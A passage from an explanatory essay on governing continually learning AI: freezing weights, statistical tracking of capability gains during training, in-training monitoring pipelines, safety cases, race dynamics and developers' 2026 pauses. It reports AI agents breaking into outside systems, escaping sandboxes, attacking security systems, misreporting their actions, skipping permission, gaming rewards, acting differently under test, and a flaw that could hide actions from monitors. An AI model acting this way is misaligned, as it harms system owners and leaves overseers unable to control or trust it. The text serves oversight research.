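The Act also addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs that influence its later behavior. For example, a hiring program might rank applicants and then learn from records of whom the firm hired. Since the firm mostly hired people the program had ranked highly, the records will make its rankings look accurate. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, providers of such systems that keep learning will have to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. Freezing the weights breaks the loop until the next release, but the loop returns if the provider trains that release on the same records.

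"Intended purpose" in the Act means the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Like the FDA's intended use, it gives little information about what else the system could do. The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closer to testing capability, because they depend on whether a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exclude narrow models, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used ten times that amount of computation.

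By this test, a small network that can only design circuits would be narrow, however long its curriculum was. The model the firm distilled it from would probably be general-purpose, and freezing that model wouldn't change this, because freezing doesn't reduce the number of different tasks a model can perform.

### The case for letting a product learn

A frozen model keeps its tested behaviour, but the conditions in which it is used can change. A program that learned to read scans from one machine may do worse when the hospital buys another. The mix of patients and the standard of care can also shift. The FDA describes learning from real-world data as one of the greatest potential benefits of machine learning. Its guidance allows for local updates, which adapt the same device differently in different hospitals to suit their patients. A freeze would rule out these updates between releases,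 which could leave patients worse off.

Freezing the model can also make ordinary products less useful. An assistant that knows nothing after its training date gives outdated answers, and one that forgets its user's preferences is tiresome. OpenClaw's rapid growth suggests that many people want an agent that remembers and adapts, and accept some risk to have one. Sheth and colleagues mention a more general objection, that strict controls may delay useful work and still be ineffective. They reply that they want safety analysis before deployment, not a broad restriction on developing such systems.

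A firm can often get most of the benefits of continued learning with fixed weights. The assistant can look up recent facts instead of memorising them, and it can keep its user's preferences in a file that the user can read, correct and delete. A change to the weights is much harder to inspect, and experiments on unlearning suggest that it is also hard to undo selectively. So if a product has to learn during use, it is usually safer to store what it learns in readable notes.

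Readable notes protect people only if somebody reads them. SOUL.md was an ordinary text file, yet the additions to it reportedly went unnoticed for two weeks. In the hyperagent experiments, the programs wrote so many notes and so much code that checking everything by hand would have been a large job. Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems may come to change faster than people can audit them. A firm could limit how much the notes can grow before a person has to approve them or the system has to repeat its original tests.

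Written notes are not enough for some services. A robot whose joints wear out, for example, may need small adjustments to its control network. Here, a plan based on the FDA's approach seems better than a strict freeze. The firm could allow updates only to the part of the network that controls the joints, cap the size of those updates, and regularly compare the robot with the version it first sold. These restrictions would still limit the robot's ability to learn new kinds of jobs.

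### Harm before the freeze

Freezing a model before release does not prevent harm during training. An agent that practises on real computers can damage them long before it becomes a product, even if the final checkpoint is safe. Zhang and colleagues ran all the code their agents wrote inside isolated containers, with no general access to outside networks and with limits on time, memory and computation. They also logged every change. These precautions protected the outside world while the system was still changing, when earlier tests could not show what the next version would do.

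Training can also produce a checkpoint that the firm should never have created, such as one that is expert at breaking into computers. Even if the firm decides not to release it, somebody could steal the weights. To prevent this, the firm has to notice the ability while it is still developing and stop the run.

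## Measuring capability gain while training runs

To stop a run in time, a developer has to know what the latest checkpoint can do and how fast that is changing. For a bounded service, the tests have to cover both the job and abilities the job doesn't need. A developer who tracks only the job will see the product improve but could miss growth in those other abilities.

Suppose the circuit firm is still training its general model on problems the model generates, and tests a checkpoint at the end of every week. The results might look like this (the scores are invented).

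| End of week | Circuits that meet the specification | Security flaws found in test programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 4% |
| 2 | 72% | 5% |
| 3 | 78% | 8% |
| 4 | 80% | 15% |

In week 2 the model gained 12 points on circuits and 1 on security flaws. In week 4 it gained 2 and 7, so by then the firm was paying mostly to improve an ability it did not want to sell. The levels alone look harmless because the model is still far better at circuits than at security flaws.

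To compare weeks fairly, the firm should divide each gain by the computation that produced it. If $s_a(c)$ is the score for ability $a$ after the run has used computation $c$, the rate between two checkpoints is

$$g_a = \frac{s_a(c_2) - s_a(c_1)}{c_2 - c_1}.$$

Rates of gain for different abilities are hard to compare, because 7 points on an easy test may mean less than 2 points on a hard one. Comparing an ability's rate with its own earlier rate is safer. A high rate is only a warning. The service has outgrown its purpose once an ability it doesn't need passes a level the firm chose before training, however quickly it got there.

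### Measures from open-ended learning

Researchers in open-ended learning have a related problem, which is how to tell whether a system without a fixed goal is still getting anywhere. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, proposed a running count called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

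- At its creation, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents that the run has produced so far, including retired ones.
- Some agent eventually solves it.

The system could earn credit for reinventing old challenges if there were no comparison with retired agents, and for impossible challenges if no solution were required.

In experiments with simulated two-legged walkers, the count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, because it had run out of useful variations on its stumps and gaps. The enhanced version shapes the ground with a small neural network that can grow more complex. Its count rose almost in a straight line for all 60,000 iterations.

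*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) describes ANNECS as a measure of how much interesting new content an algorithm generates. This differs from how much the agents have learned. Growth in the count slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations because the courses had become harder and took longer to master. A late course also counts the same as an early one, although Wang and colleagues found late courses much harder to solve with standard training methods.

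The count has two further drawbacks for a firm. It lags, because a new course adds nothing until an agent solves it. It can also rise without any single checkpoint becoming more broadly capable, because POET's agents specialise.

Wang and colleagues also measure whether a new course differs in kind from earlier ones or is only harder. They run all the agents on it, clip very high and very low scores, and rank the agents. They then convert the ranks to evenly spaced numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 and calculate the distance between this list and another course's list. They give the example of a walker that keeps one leg raised, which comes last on flat ground because it wastes energy but first on a course with high stumps because it can clear them.

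Suppose there are five walkers and the other four keep their order. The lists are then (0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25, −0.5) for flat ground and (0.25, 0, −0.25, −0.5, 0.5) for stumps, and the distance is

$$\sqrt{4 \times 0.25^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.12.$$

A course that lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged is at distance zero. The circuit firm could make a similar comparison by testing its saved checkpoints on a new kind of problem. If later checkpoints still do better than earlier ones, the problem probably demands more of the same skill. If the order changes, training may have moved on to a different skill.

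Another approach is to track score percentiles on tasks the agent has not practised. One checkpoint might score 50% on every task, while another scores 100% on half of them and zero on the rest. Their averages are equal, but their 20th percentiles are 50% and zero. DeepMind tracked its XLand agents this way, after adjusting for differences in the highest score each game allows. Percentiles show how widely an agent succeeds but not on which tasks, so they could stay the same while it loses one skill and gains another.

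Learning progress is the recent change in an agent's success at a task. Some curriculum generators use it to choose what the agent should practise next. It is close to zero both for tasks the agent has mastered and for tasks it can't begin to learn, so a fall in average learning progress may mean that training has succeeded or that it is stuck. It is also noisy. If each measurement uses ten attempts, a rise from three successes to five looks like a gain of 20 percentage points but may be luck.

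All these measures cover only tasks that the curriculum can generate. Zhao and colleagues' coding model practised only on programs but improved more at mathematics than at programming. A count, percentile or learning-progress score calculated from its exercises would not have measured the improvement in mathematics.

### A separate battery of tests

The firm therefore needs other tests for off-purpose capability. They should cover dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws, skills close to the job, and a broad sample of unrelated subjects, because training can improve skills that seem unconnected to it, as poker does with mathematics. The firm has to keep these tests away from the generator, or they will become part of the curriculum and the model will practise on them.

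It is easy to make such a battery too small. Suppose a model solves 5% of the tasks for some ability at one checkpoint and 12% at the next. The usual check is to divide the rise by the amount that chance would typically contribute, which gives a z-score. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and each test has $n$ tasks,

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}}.$$

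With 100 tasks, $z$ is about 1.8. If the model had not changed, luck would still produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time, so a firm could see the measured ability more than double and still not know whether the model had changed. With 400 tasks, $z$ is about 3.6, and the chance falls to roughly one in 3,000.

This calculation treats the two tests as separate samples. If both checkpoints attempt the same 100 tasks, the firm can learn more by recording which results changed. Suppose the later checkpoint solves the same five tasks as before and seven new ones. All seven changes are in the same direction, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. If it instead solves nine new tasks and fails at two that it used to solve, the total is again 12, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 6.5% of the time.

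Testing many abilities at once produces false alarms. If the firm tests 40 abilities and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it will get about two alarms per checkpoint even when nothing has changed. It can rule out most of these by retesting the flagged abilities on fresh tasks. If the retest has the same 5% risk, only about one checkpoint in ten would still produce a false alarm.

### How much can happen between tests

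An ability can grow unnoticed between tests and while the firm waits for results. If it grows by $g$ points a day, tests are $\Delta$ days apart and results take $r$ days, the unseen gain can reach $g(\Delta + r)$ points. The firm should set its alarm at least that far below the level it wants to avoid. For example, if that level is 30%, the ability grows by 2 points a day and results take one day, the alarm should be no higher than $(28 - 2\Delta)$%.

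| Days between tests | Largest unseen gain | Alarm level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 points | 26% |
| 5 | 12 points | 18% |
| 10 | 22 points | 8% |

Anthropic's early safety policy had a margin of this sort. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* praises it as a "safety buffer".

Daily tests use computation, and they make each change harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% in a day with a z-score of 2 takes about 1,100 tasks. Comparing each checkpoint with several older ones helps, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. With 400 tasks, the circuit firm's rise from 5% to 8% in week 3 has a z-score of only 1.7, but its rise from 4% to 8% since week 1 has a z-score of 2.4.

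Abilities may also grow in jumps. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders learned to lock the ramps away about 10 million games after the seekers began to use them. A researcher who tested every 50 million games could have missed this response for 40 million games.

Developers have often tied their tests to computation instead of dates. In its first safety framework, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised an evaluation at every doubling of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic set the interval at a fourfold increase in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, and Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold increase in its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024. All three developers have since revised these documents.

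When tests are run each time total computation grows by a fixed factor, the gaps between them become very long in a large run. With a test at every doubling, half of all the computation so far has come after the last test just before the next one is due. The share is three quarters with a test at every fourfold increase and five sixths with one at every sixfold increase.

Such a rule works even less well for a pretrained model that practises on its own exercises. The original training may have used so much computation that the practice never doubles the total, so no test is ever required. Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly addressed this by also planning tests for every three months of further training. The simplest remedy for the circuit firm is to count computation from the start of the self-generated curriculum.

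### Which results make developers act

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that testing typically takes place before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it runs evaluations throughout training.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* explains the two thresholds OpenAI has had since April 2025 for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development. The Critical threshold therefore matters most during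 a training run.

Both thresholds are much too high to keep a service bounded. *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A circuit-design service could learn to write software, give legal advice and find ordinary security flaws without coming near either threshold, so the firm training it has to set its own, lower ones.

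By November 2026, OpenAI also required a safety review before its own staff could start using a model from research, and another before release to customers, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These reviews are natural points to check for off-purpose abilities, but the longest open-ended training may take place entirely within the research stage, before either review.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with this more directly. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, for example by time, training computation or stage of development, and a full assessment before release. The safety part of the Code covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance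 Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and will revise a report if further training changes what a model can do. A small circuit-design service would fall outside these rules, although the general model behind it might not.

#### A single number for general ability

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared capability thresholds and show that they have sufficient safeguards before going past each one. It wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token before seeing it, and the text has $N$ tokens, then

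$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

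Perplexity can miss gains in reasoning, which is a serious problem here because much of what a language model gains from self-generated exercises may be better reasoning. It is also a single number covering all subjects, so it can't show whether a model has improved at circuits or at chemistry. Regulators could use it to help decide which general models to examine, but the circuit firm would learn very little from it about its product.

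### Watching the run itself

Scheduled tests only sample what a model can do, but a developer can also monitor what it does during training. OpenAI expanded this monitoring considerably after its agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Previously, OpenAI had concentrated on frontier training runs and on internal use of its most advanced models. By 18 August, the date of OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. For Astra, a newer model that may have critical hacking abilities, it covered all use with tools.

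The monitoring works in stages:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computation and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system has surfaced a concern.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

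OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, where inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. Monitoring work that runs on 1,000 chips would therefore take about 200 more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the company did not say how much of its computation it monitors, so the total compute needed is unknown. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI called for California to require monitoring during training and evaluation under SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI.

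Monitoring can't replace the battery of tests, because it responds only to what the model does. A model could get steadily better at finding security flaws for weeks without attacking anything or triggering an alert. But monitoring covers the training tasks themselves, including exercises that nobody has read, so it may reveal an untested ability the first time the model uses it.

### Making the argument before training starts

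On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before a training run begins. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI applies the idea to reinforcement learning, and its guidelines do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

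According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

The circuit firm's safety case could state which abilities the firm will test, how often, at what level it will act, and why it expects to notice a change before that level is reached. A reviewer could then object that 100 tasks are too few or that the interval between tests is too long, which is much easier to do before the firm has spent money on the run.

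IT之家 also reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace everything they used a misaligned model for, such as generating data or scoring answers. Such tracing is especially useful with a self-generated curriculum, because one checkpoint may generate the exercises for the next. If the firm later finds something wrong with the week-3 checkpoint, it needs to know which exercises that checkpoint generated and which later checkpoints were trained on them.

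OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. An open-ended curriculum makes this harder, since the safety case has to cover tasks that do not yet exist. The safety case can still be quite specific about what the firm will do when a test gives a bad result.

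### Where the tests fail

A test stops being informative once a model solves nearly everything in it. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

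If a test is too easy, the model's score levels off near the maximum, just as it would if the model had stopped improving. If every task is too hard, the score stays at zero while the model acquires most of the skills it needs to solve them. The firm therefore needs tasks that range from easy to well beyond the model's present ability.

Sheth and colleagues argue that tests for open-ended systems should evolve along with the systems. A changing test makes scores hard to compare over time, because 40% on this month's tasks may reflect more ability than 60% on last month's. The firm can largely solve this problem by saving checkpoints and running the old ones on each harder set of tasks it introduces, to see when the ability began to grow.

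A test battery also misses abilities and behaviour that it wasn't designed to test for. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and then restored limited access.

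The firm can partly address this by looking for change in general. Sheth and colleagues suggest a budget for how much, or how quickly, an open-ended system's successive outputs may change. The circuit firm could give two checkpoints the same large and varied set of requests and measure the gap between their answers with the formula used in distillation to compare a teacher with a student. If the gap suddenly grew, the firm would have reason to look more closely, even if every score in its battery had stayed the same. But a harmless change of style could also use up the budget, and a dangerous skill might show up in only a few answers and barely change the gap.

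A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

### What a measured gain should trigger

When an unneeded ability reaches its alarm level, the circuit firm can reasonably stop the run, narrow the training or reclassify the product.

Stopping the run is right if the ability is dangerous or if performance on the job has stopped improving. In the firm's table, week 4 added only 2 points on circuits. Returning to the week 3 checkpoint would lose those 2 points and undo a rise from 8% to 15% in finding security flaws. The firm should also delete the later checkpoint or guard it closely, since stopping the run doesn't remove weights that already exist.

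OpenAI made a similar decision at a later stage, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before going further with a task. OpenAI hoped to train new models from the same base. It was responding to bad conduct rather than a gain in ability, but the decision shows that a developer can discard the result of one round of training and keep the base model.

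Narrowing the curriculum makes more sense while the model is still improving at its job. In week 3 the model gained 6 points on circuits and 3 on security flaws, so the firm might remove some programming exercises from the generator and continue from the week-2 checkpoint. It then has to repeat the tests, because the exercises it removed may not have caused the gain on security flaws. If the score on security flaws keeps rising, the firm can finish the training under tight security and extract a smaller circuit designer afterwards.

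The firm might also decide it wants the new ability. An electronics customer, for example, could reasonably ask for a service that designs a circuit and writes the software to run it. If so, the firm should reclassify the product by changing its stated purpose, drawing up a new list of unneeded abilities and testing it again from the beginning.

Reclassifying the service is usually the easiest response to an alarm because the firm doesn't have to give up any ability. If the firm does this after every alarm, it will end up with a general system that it still calls a service. Somebody outside the team that runs the training should therefore decide, before it starts, which abilities no new description can justify.

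## Competitive pressure to keep open-ended training running

A firm that reclassifies its service after every alarm may be doing so because it fears its competitors. Suppose the circuit firm has a rival whose general model also trains on problems it generates for itself. If the firm stops its run after week 3 and the rival carries on, customers may soon prefer the rival's circuits. The argument that developers will keep training, even if they would like to set limits, has four premises:

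1. Continued open-ended training produces better products.
2. Caps and freezes cost performance or time.
3. Rivals will not accept that cost.
4. Outsiders cannot easily verify that a developer has held back.

If all four are true, a developer has reason to keep training even if it would prefer everybody to stop.

### A race between two firms

Suppose firms A and B compete for a market worth 10, and each decides whether to stop at its cap or keep training. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one keeps training, it wins 8 and leaves 2 for the other. Each firm that keeps training also lowers both firms' payoffs by 2, through accidents, stricter laws and lost public trust. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

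| | B stops | B keeps training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stops | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A keeps training | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Firm A does better by training whether or not firm B does, since it gets 6 instead of 5 if B stops and 1 instead of 0 if B trains. B is in the same position, so both train and get 1 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had stopped.

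The dilemma depends on how much of the market a firm wins through the extra training. Let $x$ be the amount a firm takes from a rival that has stopped training, which is 3 in the table. The firm's own training costs it 2, so training is profitable only if $x > 2$. If $x$ were only 1, both firms would stop without any agreement or inspector.

The firms could also escape the dilemma if they face the same choice repeatedly and can see what the other did. Each could then stop for as long as the other does. A firm that broke this arrangement would gain 1 immediately and lose 4 in every later round, so it would keep to the arrangement if it valued a payoff in the next round at least a fifth as much as one in the current round. The arrangement fails if a single round settles the contest.

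*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions, but the less careful the winner is, the more likely a disaster becomes. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. This is roughly because a team that knows a rival is close behind also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

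The model fits a race for a decisive breakthrough much better than the market for circuit design, where several firms can do well at once. But the circuit-design firm may depend on a general AI model from a developer that believes it is in such a race.

### Whether more training makes a better product

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems will soon learn mainly from their own experience. They think that developers are running out of human data good enough to improve the strongest models, and that imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. One of their examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

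Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn over months or years instead of in short, separate episodes. A health agent might follow a person's sleep, exercise and diet for months and adjust its advice to what worked. A firm that stopped such an agent from learning would remove much of the product's value. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

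Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn this way, and investors put about a billion dollars into it in 2026. That money gives the company a strong reason to keep going, though it isn't evidence that the products will work.

The evidence that longer training on self-generated curricula keeps improving models is mixed. The model in *R-Zero* got worse after a few rounds, and AdA's progress levelled off after about a month. More training improves a product only while the model is still learning from the curriculum and what it learns helps with the product's job.

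Many jobs also don't need the strongest model available. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at Nvidia estimated that small specialised models could handle 40 to 70% of the calls that three open-source agent programs make to large models. They judged this from the programs' tasks and didn't test it by swapping the models, so the true share may be quite different.

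Customers may prefer a model that stays the same. A business that has built software around one version of a model has to retest that software when the model changes, which is why OpenAI lets developers keep using date-stamped versions. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

These preferences make it easier to freeze a product, but they don't give the developer a reason to stop training its successor, because customers who want the current version to stay fixed may still want the next one to be much better.

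### What restraint costs

How far restraint sets a developer back depends on where the developer applies it. *Reframing Superintelligence* distinguishes basic AI research from its applications. Basic research produces better algorithms, architectures and training methods, and Drexler thinks AI systems could do much of it very quickly with little human oversight. Applications affect people directly, so developers need to pay closer attention to what people want from them. Human oversight of applications therefore need not slow the research, and a firm can keep its products bounded without falling behind in technology.

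Events in 2026 weaken the first half of this argument. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before the system became a product. OpenAI then isolated its research systems more strictly, which it said caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". So some oversight does slow research, at least when it involves capable agents with access to tools.

Drexler also argues that competition gives leaders little reason to hand strategic decisions over to AI. A chief executive can have AI systems prepare options and predict their consequences in minutes, then make the final choice. Strategic decisions are rare and high-stakes, so the delay while a person thinks is a relatively small disadvantage. Leaders also have an interest in keeping their authority.

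*The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives its author's personal views, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people assisted by AI. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a powerful incentive to take their "hands off the wheel". Ngo makes a similar point about chief executives who can no longer improve on an AI system's strategy.

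The disagreement is mostly about how long human judgement will remain useful. Drexler is right that a short delay is a small sacrifice if human judgement still improves the outcome. Otherwise the delay has no such benefit, though owners might still accept it to stay in control. People made the decisions to pause training in 2026, but an open-ended curriculum involves many smaller decisions about what the system should practise next, and developers have already given those to the generator.

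### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most valuable training in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no competitor will accept the disadvantages of restraint.

#### The August pauses

The attack on Hugging Face was one of two events that led OpenAI to act. The other was its 7 August announcement, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

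According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when OpenAI published the account on 1 September.

The same account gives some evidence that OpenAI's safety work had an effect. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running projects, so the pause may have contributed little.

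Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, first reported by the company on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, their training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the company's reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September.

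Fortune (2026) reports that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments, where models can learn to earn reward in unintended ways, as a source of the problem. The pauses therefore affected the kind of training that open-ended curricula rely on. They also show that a developer can stop selected environments and leave the rest running, which is less disruptive than stopping everything.

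The two companies were holding back at around the same time, without any public agreement. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Even so, neither company stopped releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in early September, and OpenAI was preparing to release Astra.

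#### The September pause

OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

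Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during the 11 days when OpenAI's training was at a standstill. Ten days before the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary on Anthropic's announcements, gives the release date. Anthropic would have finished most of the model's training before the standstill, so the release doesn't prove that it sped up in response. But OpenAI's customers could now compare its products with a newer rival while its training was stopped.

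The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* summarises a *Washington Post* report that noted the same contrast among leading companies, which kept releasing advanced models while calling for slower development.

#### The delay announced in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

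Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, though alignment and security research are exempt. The wait is closely related to open-ended training because a model that helps train its successor may also write the successor's exercises.

OpenAI published its proposal for shared capability thresholds the same day, in an essay by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They argued that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind, and proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They wrote that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" to OpenAI. They did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's.

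#### How much the pauses cost

According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI, Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An 11-day pause would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead, and a six-week delay would use up nearly half. These are upper estimates, because the company may continue other useful work in the meantime.

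A week of delay also means losing more progress than it used to. The same story reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Faster progress also leaves less time to notice problems, which strengthens the case for a pause as well as the case against one.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay. The company had just joined the stock market, and Tech Trenches points out that a major index provider was adding Anthropic to its indexes at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy.

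Competition can also reward caution. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so this could have some influence, but only for practices that researchers can see and care about.

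The 2026 pauses refute the strongest version of the third premise, which is that no developer will ever stop while its rivals continue. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would pause for long, because three of the four followed incidents that made continuing look dangerous or embarrassing, and the completed ones lasted weeks at most. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggested judging a pause by whether it gives developers enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than by its length. On that view, 11 days could be long enough for a configuration error but far too short for a model whose aims nobody understands.

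### Whether outsiders can check

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know whether its delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't know when the run starts. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to continue.

A filing Anthropic made with regulators before its shares went on sale gives some independent reason to believe the announcement. It mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a company that makes false statements in such a filing faces legal penalties. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, but objects that the dates still depend on the company's word.

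The 14-day wait is harder to check because it depends on the purpose of the research, and the same experiment might make a model both safer and more capable. For example, a project that teaches a model to notice its own mistakes could count as alignment research, although it would probably also make the model better at programming. Anthropic decides how to classify each project.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. thezvi says they have let evaluators in but have not provided everything this promise implied, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even limited access can be useful. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its production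 safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

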